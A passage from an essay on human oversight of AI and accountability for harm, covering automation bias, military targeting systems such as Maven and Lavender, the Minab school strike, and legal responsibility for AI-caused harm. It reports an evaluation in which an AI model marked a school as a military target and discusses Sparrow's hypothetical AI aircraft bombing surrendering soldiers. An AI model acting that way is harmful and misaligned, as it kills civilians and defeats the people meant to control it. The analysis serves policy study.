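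The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as good judgment, since an officer should trust a tested system more. But in this experiment the advice was wrong equally often under both descriptions. An army that vouches for a system too early may therefore lead its best-trained officers to trust it too much.

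People can also trust a system too little. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Making a system more accurate doesn't solve over-reliance. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. If 396 of 400 recommendations are right, a reviewer gets very little practice at finding the four that are wrong.

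### Are people and AI better together?

An overseer might miss many errors and still improve the overall result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for such an improvement by pooling earlier experiments. According to MIT Sloan, where Malone teaches, it analysed 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Martech Zone, a marketing site, puts the shortfall at 0.23 standard deviations, which is fairly small.

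The site also claims that the combination did worse than "either working alone", which is a common misreading. Suppose a system sorts 90 of 100 cases correctly and a person sorts 70 correctly. The person reviews the system's answers and overrules 15 of them, correcting five errors and spoiling ten right answers. Together they get 85 right, fewer than the system alone but many more than the person alone. The reviewer caught half of the system's errors but still lowered the total because she couldn't reliably tell when it was wrong.

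Combinations of people and AI tended to lose accuracy when the task was to make a decision and to gain accuracy when it was to create something, such as a text. They also gained when people were better than the AI at the task, and lost when the AI was better. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, according to the abstract that The Living Library reprints, so they don't cover today's models. Today's models outperform people at more tasks, so if the pattern still holds, human review will lower average accuracy more often than it did then.

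*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) goes further and infers that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. This doesn't follow, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared each combination with the better party alone. If the system in the example improves to 96 and the reviewer lowers that to 92, the pair scores worse than the system alone but still better than its old score of 85.

Average accuracy is also a poor measure of safety. If the five errors the reviewer corrected were airliners marked as bombers, and the ten correct answers she overrode were cheap drones she let through, most people would want to keep her. An overseer of dangerous systems mainly has to catch the rare mistakes that do the most harm, and the experiments mostly didn't test for those.

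### How much can one person review?

If a system produces 400 recommendations a day, one person can review them all in 2.2 hours at 20 seconds each. At five minutes each, the reviews take 33 hours, a full day's work for four people. The purchasing agent's supervisor, who has to follow hundreds of orders, has the same problem as an officer with a list of targets.

In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site *Local Call* reported on Lavender, an Israeli system that helps find suspected militants in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that it was a man. Officers believed that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong. At that rate, 400 recommendations would contain about 40 mistakes, and checking the target's sex would catch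 few of them.

The Israeli army denied this account. It said that it uses no AI system to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues consider the reports that decisions took seconds "likely incorrect", citing later reporting in the *Washington Post*. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

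Neither the army nor the reporters have published records of how long reviews took, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an army can require an independent examination and still leave its officers too little time for one. If commanders did accept more uncertainty, that would explain why they allowed quick reviews, but it wouldn't show that the reviews were thorough.

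AI can also reduce the number of people who might spot a mistake. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting software, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. This took 20 people, down from more than 2,000 in the original cell.

There are better records for software companies. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized firm told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and examined 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go into the product.

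| | Before the surge | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | Baseline | 3.1 times as many |
| People who review them | Baseline | 1.5 times as many |
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by software | About 19% | About 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

Each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and handled the increase by approving twice as many without comment.

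Even so, the firm saw no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, called reverts, stayed flat or fell slightly. He and colleagues also describe the share of pull requests that developers merged into the product as essentially flat, although their figures show a fall from 91% to 85%. Perhaps many of the earlier human reviews had caught little, or the software reviewers caught the same things. But a steady share of a much larger total still means more reverts. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain, so they don't rule out hidden problems.

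Other studies of code review report mixed results. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by people working with AI received no explicit review before developers closed them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than those from humans, and He et al. also found slightly more comments on AI-written changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured comments per thousand lines of code, which by June 2026 had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for changes made with AI and to 46% for other changes. These results are compatible if changes have grown longer, because a reviewer can write more comments on each change and still examine less of it.

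### Several reviewers with the same information

An organisation that doubts one reviewer may add more. Suppose a system makes 100 errors and its output passes through three reviewers in turn, who would each catch 70% of the errors alone. If they err independently, 30 errors pass the first reviewer, nine pass the second and about three pass the third. If all three miss the same errors, 30 get through, as many as with one reviewer.

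Most real cases lie in between. Suppose 20 of the 100 errors can't be seen on the screen that all three reviewers use, and each reviewer independently catches seven in eight of the other 80. Each reviewer alone still catches 70 of the 100. But about 20 errors get past all three, and a fourth reviewer at the same screen would barely change that. More levels of review help only if people at different levels have different information.

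In 2000, Skitka and colleagues compared people working in pairs with people working alone on simulated flights. The pairs were just as likely to miss events that an automated aid didn't announce and to follow its wrong instructions.

The Patriot accidents of 2003, in which US batteries killed three allied airmen, show how human overseers can miss a system's error in war. In March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission. The software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the jet's identification signal was apparently not working. A British inquiry reported that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and to trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as it changed course. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew also lacked a wider picture of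 the air traffic, which might have shown them the error.

Ten days later, Patriots shot down the American F-18 on the order of an officer a level above the individual batteries. His position gave him more authority but no separate way to find out whether the missile on the display was real. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by a habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

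### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The safest summary of the death toll is more than 150, including at least 123 children, as reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported in March that at least 168 people had died, citing UN and Iranian officials. A UN-backed fact-finding mission later counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

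Some of the facts are public. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, on land that had once belonged to the base. Satellite images show that the wall separating the two was built between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website. US forces used Maven in the campaign and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Most of what we know about the decision comes from unnamed officials who described an internal Pentagon investigation to Bloomberg. They said that flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI had contributed to the strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military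 facility. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also blamed cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians, and the short time available to finalise the targets.

EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the site as a target. Nobody has shown publicly that an AI system decided on the strike by itself. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led US Central Command, said in October that he believes a human made the final decision. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials told Semafor in March that humans were to blame because people had supplied the stale data. The Pentagon had not released its report by mid-October, so outsiders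 cannot check these accounts against the evidence.

The public record therefore doesn't support the critics' claim that AI caused the strike. But if the officials are right, the former officers' answer is also too simple. People made the mistake in the database, and others failed to catch it partly because they thought the software would. Students in Skitka's experiment made similar errors of omission when they took the lack of an alert from the aid to mean that nothing was wrong. As in the example of the three reviewers, a second or third officer who consulted the same database would have found the same wrong entry.

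Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Palantir has built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The tools could help if they search sources the first review didn't use, such as the system that held the analyst's note. If they only search the same database more thoroughly, they will probably repeat its errors.

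A test from November suggests that recent images alone may not prevent targeting errors. The evaluation company Vals gave AI models recent satellite photographs of the Minab site that showed the wall, and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5, the worst performer, marked the school in 69% of trials, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. The test was much simpler than real targeting and doesn't show that any of the models played a part in the strike. Anthropic, which makes Claude, called the results unacceptable.

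### The charge of humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to describe mentioning a human in the loop to make a system sound safe without showing that the human makes any difference. The term resembles "greenwashing", which is making a product sound kinder to the environment than it is. The researchers suggest asking what effect the person has on the decisions and whether there is evidence of it.

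In a 2022 review, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies require, and that the policies create a loophole that lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm, assign an official to oversee it, and blame the official when something goes wrong. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and to submit both to public review before they start using it.

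Green is right that the agency should have to prove its case, as the Amsterdam court expected Uber to do, because outsiders usually can't see how the reviewers work. But neither Green nor Wilson and colleagues show that human oversight is always useless, and Vaccaro and colleagues found gains where people knew more than the system. Secret military systems are also harder to review publicly than software that awards welfare benefits.

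After Minab, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans make the final decision on what to attack and when. His statement offers little reassurance by Wilson and colleagues' test, because it leaves out how long those people had, what they could see and how often they said no. It may well be true, and it is close to the standard in the Pentagon's rules.

### What improves oversight

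In Skitka's 2000 study, people who had been taught about automation bias followed fewer of the aid's wrong instructions, but they still missed just as many events that it failed to announce. Such training might have done little at Minab if staff there were waiting for a warning that never came. The West Point results suggest that skill at the task matters too, so an army that lets software identify aircraft should probably keep training its soldiers to identify them without it.

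Managers can also measure how much their reviewers catch. Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many they miss. A manufacturer could slip a few fake orders from uncertified vendors into the supervisor's queue and cancel any she approved. An army would have to do this in exercises, since a planted target in a real operation might get somebody killed. These tests would provide the kind of evidence Green wants and replace the assumed 70% in the three-reviewer example with a measured figure.

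Giving reviewers more time usually means hiring more people or reviewing fewer cases. One person could spend five minutes on each of the 80 riskiest recommendations out of 400 in under seven hours. But if the system decides which are riskiest, reviewers will miss the errors it is most confident about. Checking a random sample of the other 320 would reveal some of these. He et al. likewise advise companies to decide in advance which code can be added without human review, and to keep track of what people no longer check.

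Reviewers also need the authority to refuse, which the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems. We can learn little about this from the experiments, because no volunteer risked a career by disagreeing with the computer. A simple safeguard is to make the system wait when a reviewer runs out of time, so that she doesn't have to justify a delay. This works for an order of brake pads but not for a battery under missile attack. Managers could also look into a reviewer who has approved 400 recommendations in a row. They shouldn't set a quota of refusals, because reviewers would meet it by rejecting good recommendations.

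Independent information probably matters most, because without it the other measures only help people examine the same information more closely. Kahn and colleagues cite research that the most effective designs get people to verify a recommendation themselves, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A reviewer could write down her own judgment before she sees the system's, or consult a source that the system doesn't use. At Minab, five minutes on the internet might have been enough to find the school's website. The soldier at the air-defence battery doesn't have five minutes, so somebody has to connect his console to civilian flight plans before combat begins.

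## Who answers when a system does harm?

Suppose nobody connects the soldier's console to the civilian flight plans. An airliner descends steeply to avoid a storm, the air-defence system marks it as a bomber, the soldier doesn't stop it from firing, and everyone aboard the airliner is killed. Everyone involved has a fairly good excuse. The soldier believed his screen, his commanders had never seen the system make this mistake, and the engineers didn't know that their recordings lacked steep descents.

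### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the premise that we can justly blame people only for what they control. To have control, a person must know the relevant facts, be free to decide, and have alternatives. The manual of an ordinary machine gives its operator this control by describing what the machine will do. If the machine behaves as described, the operator is responsible for the result; otherwise the manufacturer is.

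Matthias next claims that a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. He imagines a lift in an office tower that learns traffic patterns by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer didn't write the rule that caused the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings. Better engineering can't remove all such errors, since the lift learns by making them.

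He adds that people often can't supervise such machines, which may act too fast or have more information than the person watching. He also thinks society won't give up these machines. It follows that some of them will do harm for which nobody deserves blame, because nobody had enough control over them.

The weak point in Matthias's argument is the step from unpredictable actions to a lack of control. A lift maker can estimate how often passengers will be stranded without predicting which ones. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee that the machine will work in a given case. But people can answer for taking a risk without predicting the particular accident. Matthias accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling these lifts without a proper warning. His argument is therefore strongest for harms of a kind that nobody had reason to expect.

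*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the problem to war. In its example, an aircraft run by an AI system deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The system didn't malfunction. It may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. If the programmers warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. The programmers also can't control what a learning system later decides, any more than parents can control their grown children.

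The commander is a better candidate, because an officer who fires artillery answers for shells that go astray. But the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less her orders determine what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame her.

The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks punishment has to make the guilty party suffer, in a way we would regret if that party turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer this way would count as a person, so sending it to war in place of a human would no longer spare a life.

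His last premise is that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considers this the least respect we owe an enemy. He concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons if nobody can be held responsible for the deaths they cause.

Sparrow's conclusion does not apply to all autonomous weapons. He accepts that existing ones are similar enough to artillery for the commander to answer for them. He also accepts that having a human approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, though he expects the speed of combat and the jamming of radio links to remove people from the decision. But he sees a version of the same problem when a pilot approves an attack because software has labelled an aircraft as hostile. The soldier at the battery is in much the same position as that pilot.

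Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control but are too young to blame. The comparison partly weakens his argument. International law makes it a crime to use children under 15 in combat, and in 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of it. The judges could punish Lubanga for sending children into battle without deciding who was to blame for each shot. Governments could likewise make it a crime to deploy a weapon that nobody can control. This wouldn't identify who is responsible for a particular death, as Sparrow requires, but it would give commanders a strong reason not to use such a weapon.

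### Replies to the argument

Many officers would say that whoever decides to use a system answers for what it does. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler argues that any gap in responsibility comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from the technology. A commander who lets a system attack certain types of target within set limits has delegated the execution but not the responsibility. He compares her to a US Navy captain, who answers for a collision even if asleep at the time.

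In Filler's example, the captain loses her command. A navy can do this because it no longer trusts her to run a ship, without proving that she committed a crime. Sparrow's complaint about unfairness is therefore weak against removing a commander but much stronger against imprisoning her for something she couldn't have foreseen.

Another reply is to share the responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command already solves the problem. For the battery, the minister would answer for buying the system, the theatre commander for the list of targets and the battery commander for the automatic mode. This matches how armies make decisions, but if six people each made a small and understandable mistake, perhaps none of them did anything bad enough to punish.

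Holland Michel (2024), in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, warns that involving more people can make it harder to work out who is responsible. If an analyst can't detect an error in the software, we can't fairly blame the analyst, the planner who relied on the analysis, or the officer who approved the strike. Holland Michel wants armies to list in advance the ways a system and its users might fail, and to decide who would answer for each failure. British financial firms similarly record which senior manager is responsible for what.

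Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to prevent the gap by specifying what control would have to look like. They agree that being in the loop isn't enough, and they propose two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** people can always trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

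*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends on whether a system's behaviour changes along with its controllers' reasons and goals. Engineers usually think of control differently, as a controller causing a machine to move. The battery's commanders want to shoot down bombers and spare airliners. If the system can't tell the two apart in a steep descent, it fails the tracking condition however closely the soldier watches.

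Tracing responsibility takes more than a good log. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study of physicians, quotes the requirement that actions be traceable to "a proper moral understanding" on someone's part. For the battery, at least one person would have to know what the system can and can't do, and understand that they are answerable for using it.

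These conditions are most useful before deployment. If an army can't name anyone who meets the tracing condition, it shouldn't switch the system on, because doing so would create the gap that the conditions are supposed to prevent. After an accident, the conditions can show that control was missing, but they don't determine whom to punish.

The dispute arises partly because "responsibility" has several meanings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some forms of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal link to the harm, while criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government can therefore make someone pay for an accident more easily than it can justly imprison them for it.

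### Command responsibility, element by element

Military law already punishes some commanders for acts they didn't commit or order. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, and in the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The United States hasn't ratified either treaty.

Article 87 of the protocol requires commanders to prevent violations by the people under their control and, where necessary, to stop and report them. Commanders must also make sure that their troops know the rules, and start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate. Under Article 86, a subordinate's violation doesn't excuse a superior who knew of it, or should have known from the information she had, and didn't do everything feasible to prevent or punish it.

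Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes this failure a basis for criminal liability. A prosecutor has to prove each element.

| Element | With human soldiers | With the air-defence system |
|---|---|---|
| The commander had effective control over the forces | They obey her orders, and she can discipline them | She can set its mode and limits, but can't discipline it |
| The forces committed a crime | A soldier deliberately shot civilians | The system can't commit a crime, because it isn't a legal person |
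| She knew or should have known | She received reports, or had seen earlier abuses | She received test results or reports of earlier errors |
| She failed to take necessary and reasonable measures | She neither stopped the soldier nor reported him | She neither restricted the system nor reported the fault |
| The crime resulted from her failure to control the forces properly | Proper discipline would have prevented it | There is no crime to connect to her failure |

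The rule fits worst at its second element, which requires a crime by a subordinate, because war crimes generally require intent. The soldier at the console is a human subordinate, but he mistook the airliner for a bomber, so he probably committed no war crime. If he didn't, his commander can't be held responsible under this rule, even if she ran the battery carelessly.

A prosecutor could instead charge the commander with a crime of her own. An officer who knowingly launches a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians may be guilty of an indiscriminate attack, even if no one under her did wrong. But this requires proof of what she knew and intended, so it would cover only the worst cases.

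A commander's knowledge is also hard to prove. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) considers the argument that a commander who knows what a system can do should also have known what it would do. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected a similar argument in 2004, in the case of Bosnian Croat general Tihomir Blaškić. It required information that put him on notice of crimes, and held that knowing of some risk, however low, wasn't enough. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is broader, but a system that acts within seconds may still give its commander no warning before the harm.

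Chris Jenks, a law professor writing in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, argues that a commander's criminal responsibility can depend on whether she knew of earlier mistakes. In Jenks's example, a crewed aircraft and an AI-enabled one each hit a school, mistaking it for an enemy command post. If the commander couldn't reasonably have foreseen this, it may be that nobody is criminally liable. But if she knows about the schools, sends both aircraft on further missions, and they hit the wrong buildings again, Jenks would hold her criminally responsible for not stepping in, because the mistake was now foreseeable.

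Jenks asks why we should accept a first mistake from a person but not from a machine. One reason is that many batteries may run the same software, so several could make the same mistake before anyone investigates the first one.

Jenks also discusses "procurement accountability", a term he credits to the lawyer Geoff Corn. Under this approach, the people who tested a weapon would be criminally liable if they knew or should have known that it might mistake a school for a command post, and could have reduced the risk but didn't. The rules on command responsibility usually don't cover these people. But testers might then put fewer of their doubts in writing, unless the law protected those who reported them.

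### Miller's definition of human control

In *Command Responsibility*, the US Army lawyer Miller starts from the law and wants armies to build machines that fit it. He would define meaningful human control as the control a commander needs to command responsibly. She must be able to understand what the system can do and pass this on to her forces, limit at least when and where it operates, and find out why it did something unexpected.

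How much control a commander needs depends on the weapon and the place. Miller imagines an autonomous weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a person would. A commander could use it on a road far from any town, at hours with little traffic, with roadblocks to keep civilians out. Closer to a town, she might also need to mark hospitals and crowded districts as areas where it may not fire. In the town, she might need a human in or on the loop, and a rule for what the weapon does if jamming cuts the radio link.

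This definition makes "meaningful" something engineers can test, and it covers decisions made well before the shot. Miller concedes that a commander who did all this wouldn't be liable for an unforeseeable act, which he compares to a guidance error that sends a satellite-guided bomb into the wrong building. The commander must then investigate the act or report it to someone who can, and she may be criminally liable if she carries on as before.

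His argument that an act can be unforeseeable only the first time is too optimistic. A system may fail in a new way after every software update. Even a repeated failure may be unforeseeable to a commander in another region unless armies share reports of failures, as the Senate's draft defence act intends.

The third requirement is also hard to meet, because investigators often can't establish why an AI model behaved as it did. Miller accepts that without an explanation, a commander would probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. Miller also doesn't really solve the problem of the missing crime, since he mostly treats the system as one of the commander's subordinates.

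### What the state owes

International law can hold a state responsible without finding a guilty person. Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), the conduct of a state's organs counts as the state's own. An army is such an organ, so Malik and colleagues conclude that it doesn't matter who or what carried out an attack. If the attack was unlawful, the state owes full reparation.

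This closes the gap between states, at least on paper, but taxpayers bear the cost and nobody goes to prison. The attack must also have broken the law, and a reasonable mistake in war may not have done so. Victims usually can't bring the claim themselves, so their government has to do it and find a court with jurisdiction over the other state.

After the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay the victims' families 61.8 million dollars without admitting legal liability. Some families had also sued the government and the companies that built the ship's combat system in American courts. A federal appeals court dismissed their claims in 1992 because American law bars suits against the government over wartime combat, and the court extended this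 protection to the companies.

The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed a law of "war torts", under which states would have to pay for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, even if no individual was guilty of a crime. This would give victims a better claim to compensation, but it needs the agreement of the governments that have resisted a treaty on these weapons.

### Notifying the legislature

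A government can also settle its responsibility towards another state without telling its own citizens who authorised the attack. As a remedy, Malik and colleagues propose that a government that authorises an autonomous cyber weapon for an offensive operation that might affect civilian infrastructure should have 72 hours to notify a legislative committee with access to classified information.

The notice would confirm that the government had established internally who deployed and commanded the system, and that somebody had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. It would also identify the targets and the foreseeable side effects. The committee could question the reviewers in private and publish a censored finding. One country could start alone, without a treaty.

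The main obstacle is that few committees could lawfully receive such a notice. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and found that at most one could: the pair of US congressional intelligence committees, and only for covert action under intelligence law. Australia's statute bars its committee from examining particular operations. Britain's committee may examine one only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over. Legislatures tended to get access to secrets on the understanding that they wouldn't interfere with operations in progress.

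US military cyber operations fall under another law, which requires only a quarterly briefing, but the Pentagon must report within 48 hours a mission to kill or capture a named person. Malik and colleagues suggest building on Canada's rule, which lets a minister postpone the review of a current operation. The minister has to give reasons and must allow the review once the operation ends.

Even with new laws, the scheme would have limits. A government could avoid the duty by never making the formal finding that triggers it, so Malik and colleagues would tie the duty to the authorisation instead. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether closed questioning would expose a false report. Malicious software can spread around the world in hours, so a notice after three days would often come too late to prevent anything. The scheme carries no penalty for the people who authorised the attack.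 It also covers only cyber weapons and excludes defensive tools, so it wouldn't apply to the air-defence battery.

### How company law assigns a system's acts

A missing culprit is less of a problem in civil law, which can often make a company pay without one. But the law doesn't treat an AI agent as a person, so it isn't an agent in the legal sense, and this matters for negligence. If an employee who buys goods for a company is careless at work, the company normally has to pay for the harm, even if it chose and supervised the employee well. If software makes the same mistake, there may be no careless employee, and the victim then has to connect the harm to the company in another way.

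Responsibility is easy to assign for contracts. Nearly every US state has adopted a model law from 1999 under which software can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. When the purchasing agent orders 40 tonnes of steel, the manufacturer generally has to pay for it.

Companies also answer for what their systems tell customers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot.

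In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that a company is unlikely to succeed in blaming its own software.

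A regional court in Kiel, Germany, reached a similar result the same year. A business-information company had published a false notice that another firm faced removal from the commercial register because it had no assets. Software had produced the notice without human involvement. The court still treated the notice as the company's own statement because the company had chosen to publish information this way.

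Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. A victim who sues for negligence still has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care, for example in testing or supervising the system.

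Product liability covers some of the remaining cases. In the United States, a manufacturer generally has to pay when a manufacturing defect in its product injures someone, even if the manufacturer was careful. A revised EU directive explicitly extends product liability to software, including AI systems, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. These rules mainly cover injury and property damage. In Matthias's example, the executive whom the lift left on the 34th floor would probably get nothing, because he lost only a business opportunity.

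### The moral crumple zone

A company may pay the damages while the public or a court blames the employee who was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

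Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to release pressure but then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes couldn't replace it because somebody had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

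The control room also had no direct display of the water level. Operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core's uranium melted.

Two weeks later a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission found deeper problems in the plant's management and design, but said the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish agrees that the operators made it worse, but points out that they acted on wrong information from a control room that others had designed. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

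An accident in Arizona shows the same pattern with AI. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but they also found that Uber supervised its drivers poorly and that its software didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A prosecutor decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

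Vasquez was at fault, but she alone was convicted. Uber had given one person the tedious job of watching a car that mostly drove itself, and people do that kind of task badly. An inquiry can avoid overlooking others' responsibility by asking what each person in the chain of command could see and change, starting at the top and ending with the operator. The operator may still turn out to be the most to blame.

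### One failure in each case

The soldier at the air-defence battery probably committed no war crime, because he believed the airliner was a bomber. He may lose his post anyway. If he had a flight plan on his desk and ignored it, he could face a court martial for neglecting his duty. The battery commander could too, if she chose automatic mode knowing that airliners were using the area. Command responsibility is unlikely to reach her or the theatre commander, because nobody below them committed a crime.

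The supplier's engineers would probably escape punishment as well. If American courts followed the *Vincennes* ruling, the passengers' families couldn't sue the supplier or the army over a shot fired in wartime combat. The minister might resign. The state might pay the families but call the money a gesture of sympathy. After this first accident, there might well be no punishment for anyone and no court examination of what happened.

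In practice, the lower ranks may fare worse than senior officials. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed all 176 people aboard. Iran blamed a misaligned radar and an operator who fired without permission. In 2023 an Iranian court gave the commander of the missile system a long prison sentence and nine others one to three years. Many of the victims' families rejected the trial because they believed it protected senior officials.

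By the time of a second accident with the invented battery, the army should know about the missing recordings. Officers who had received a report about them and still left the batteries in automatic mode near civilian air routes could no longer call the mistake unforeseeable.

Suppose the consultancy that set up the purchasing agent forgot to connect it to the safety certificate records. The agent buys brake-pad material from an uncertified vendor, and the supervisor lets the order through among hundreds of others. The brakes fail and a driver dies.

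His family would sue the manufacturer. They would have to prove that the brakes were defective and caused his death, but not that anyone was careless, so it would hardly matter that an AI agent had placed the order. The manufacturer or its insurer would pay, and could then try to recover money from the vendor and the consultancy. The model's supplier would probably not be liable if the agent worked as intended with the records it had.

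The supervisor might be dismissed, although nothing on her screen showed that a certificate was missing. The head of purchasing and the chief executive would seldom pay anything themselves, and the directors would be liable to shareholders only if they had acted in bad faith. The driver's family is still much better placed than the passengers' families, because it has a defendant it can sue and doesn't have to prove that any particular person was at fault. But most such claims settle before trial, and if the settlement keeps the agent's logs confidential, the family may never learn why nobody checked the certificates.

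## Who has the last word when one party builds the system and another runs it?

In both invented accidents, the supplier of the AI model would probably escape liability, although it had more influence over the system than most of the people who might lose their jobs. The state owns one system and the manufacturer owns the other, but neither can keep its system running if the supplier withdraws the model.

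### What the supplier and the deployer control

A supplier can control how its model is used in several ways. During training, it influences which requests the model will refuse. Its terms forbid certain uses, and safeguards that run alongside the model can block a request as it arrives. The supplier can also replace the model with a new version or suspend a customer's access.

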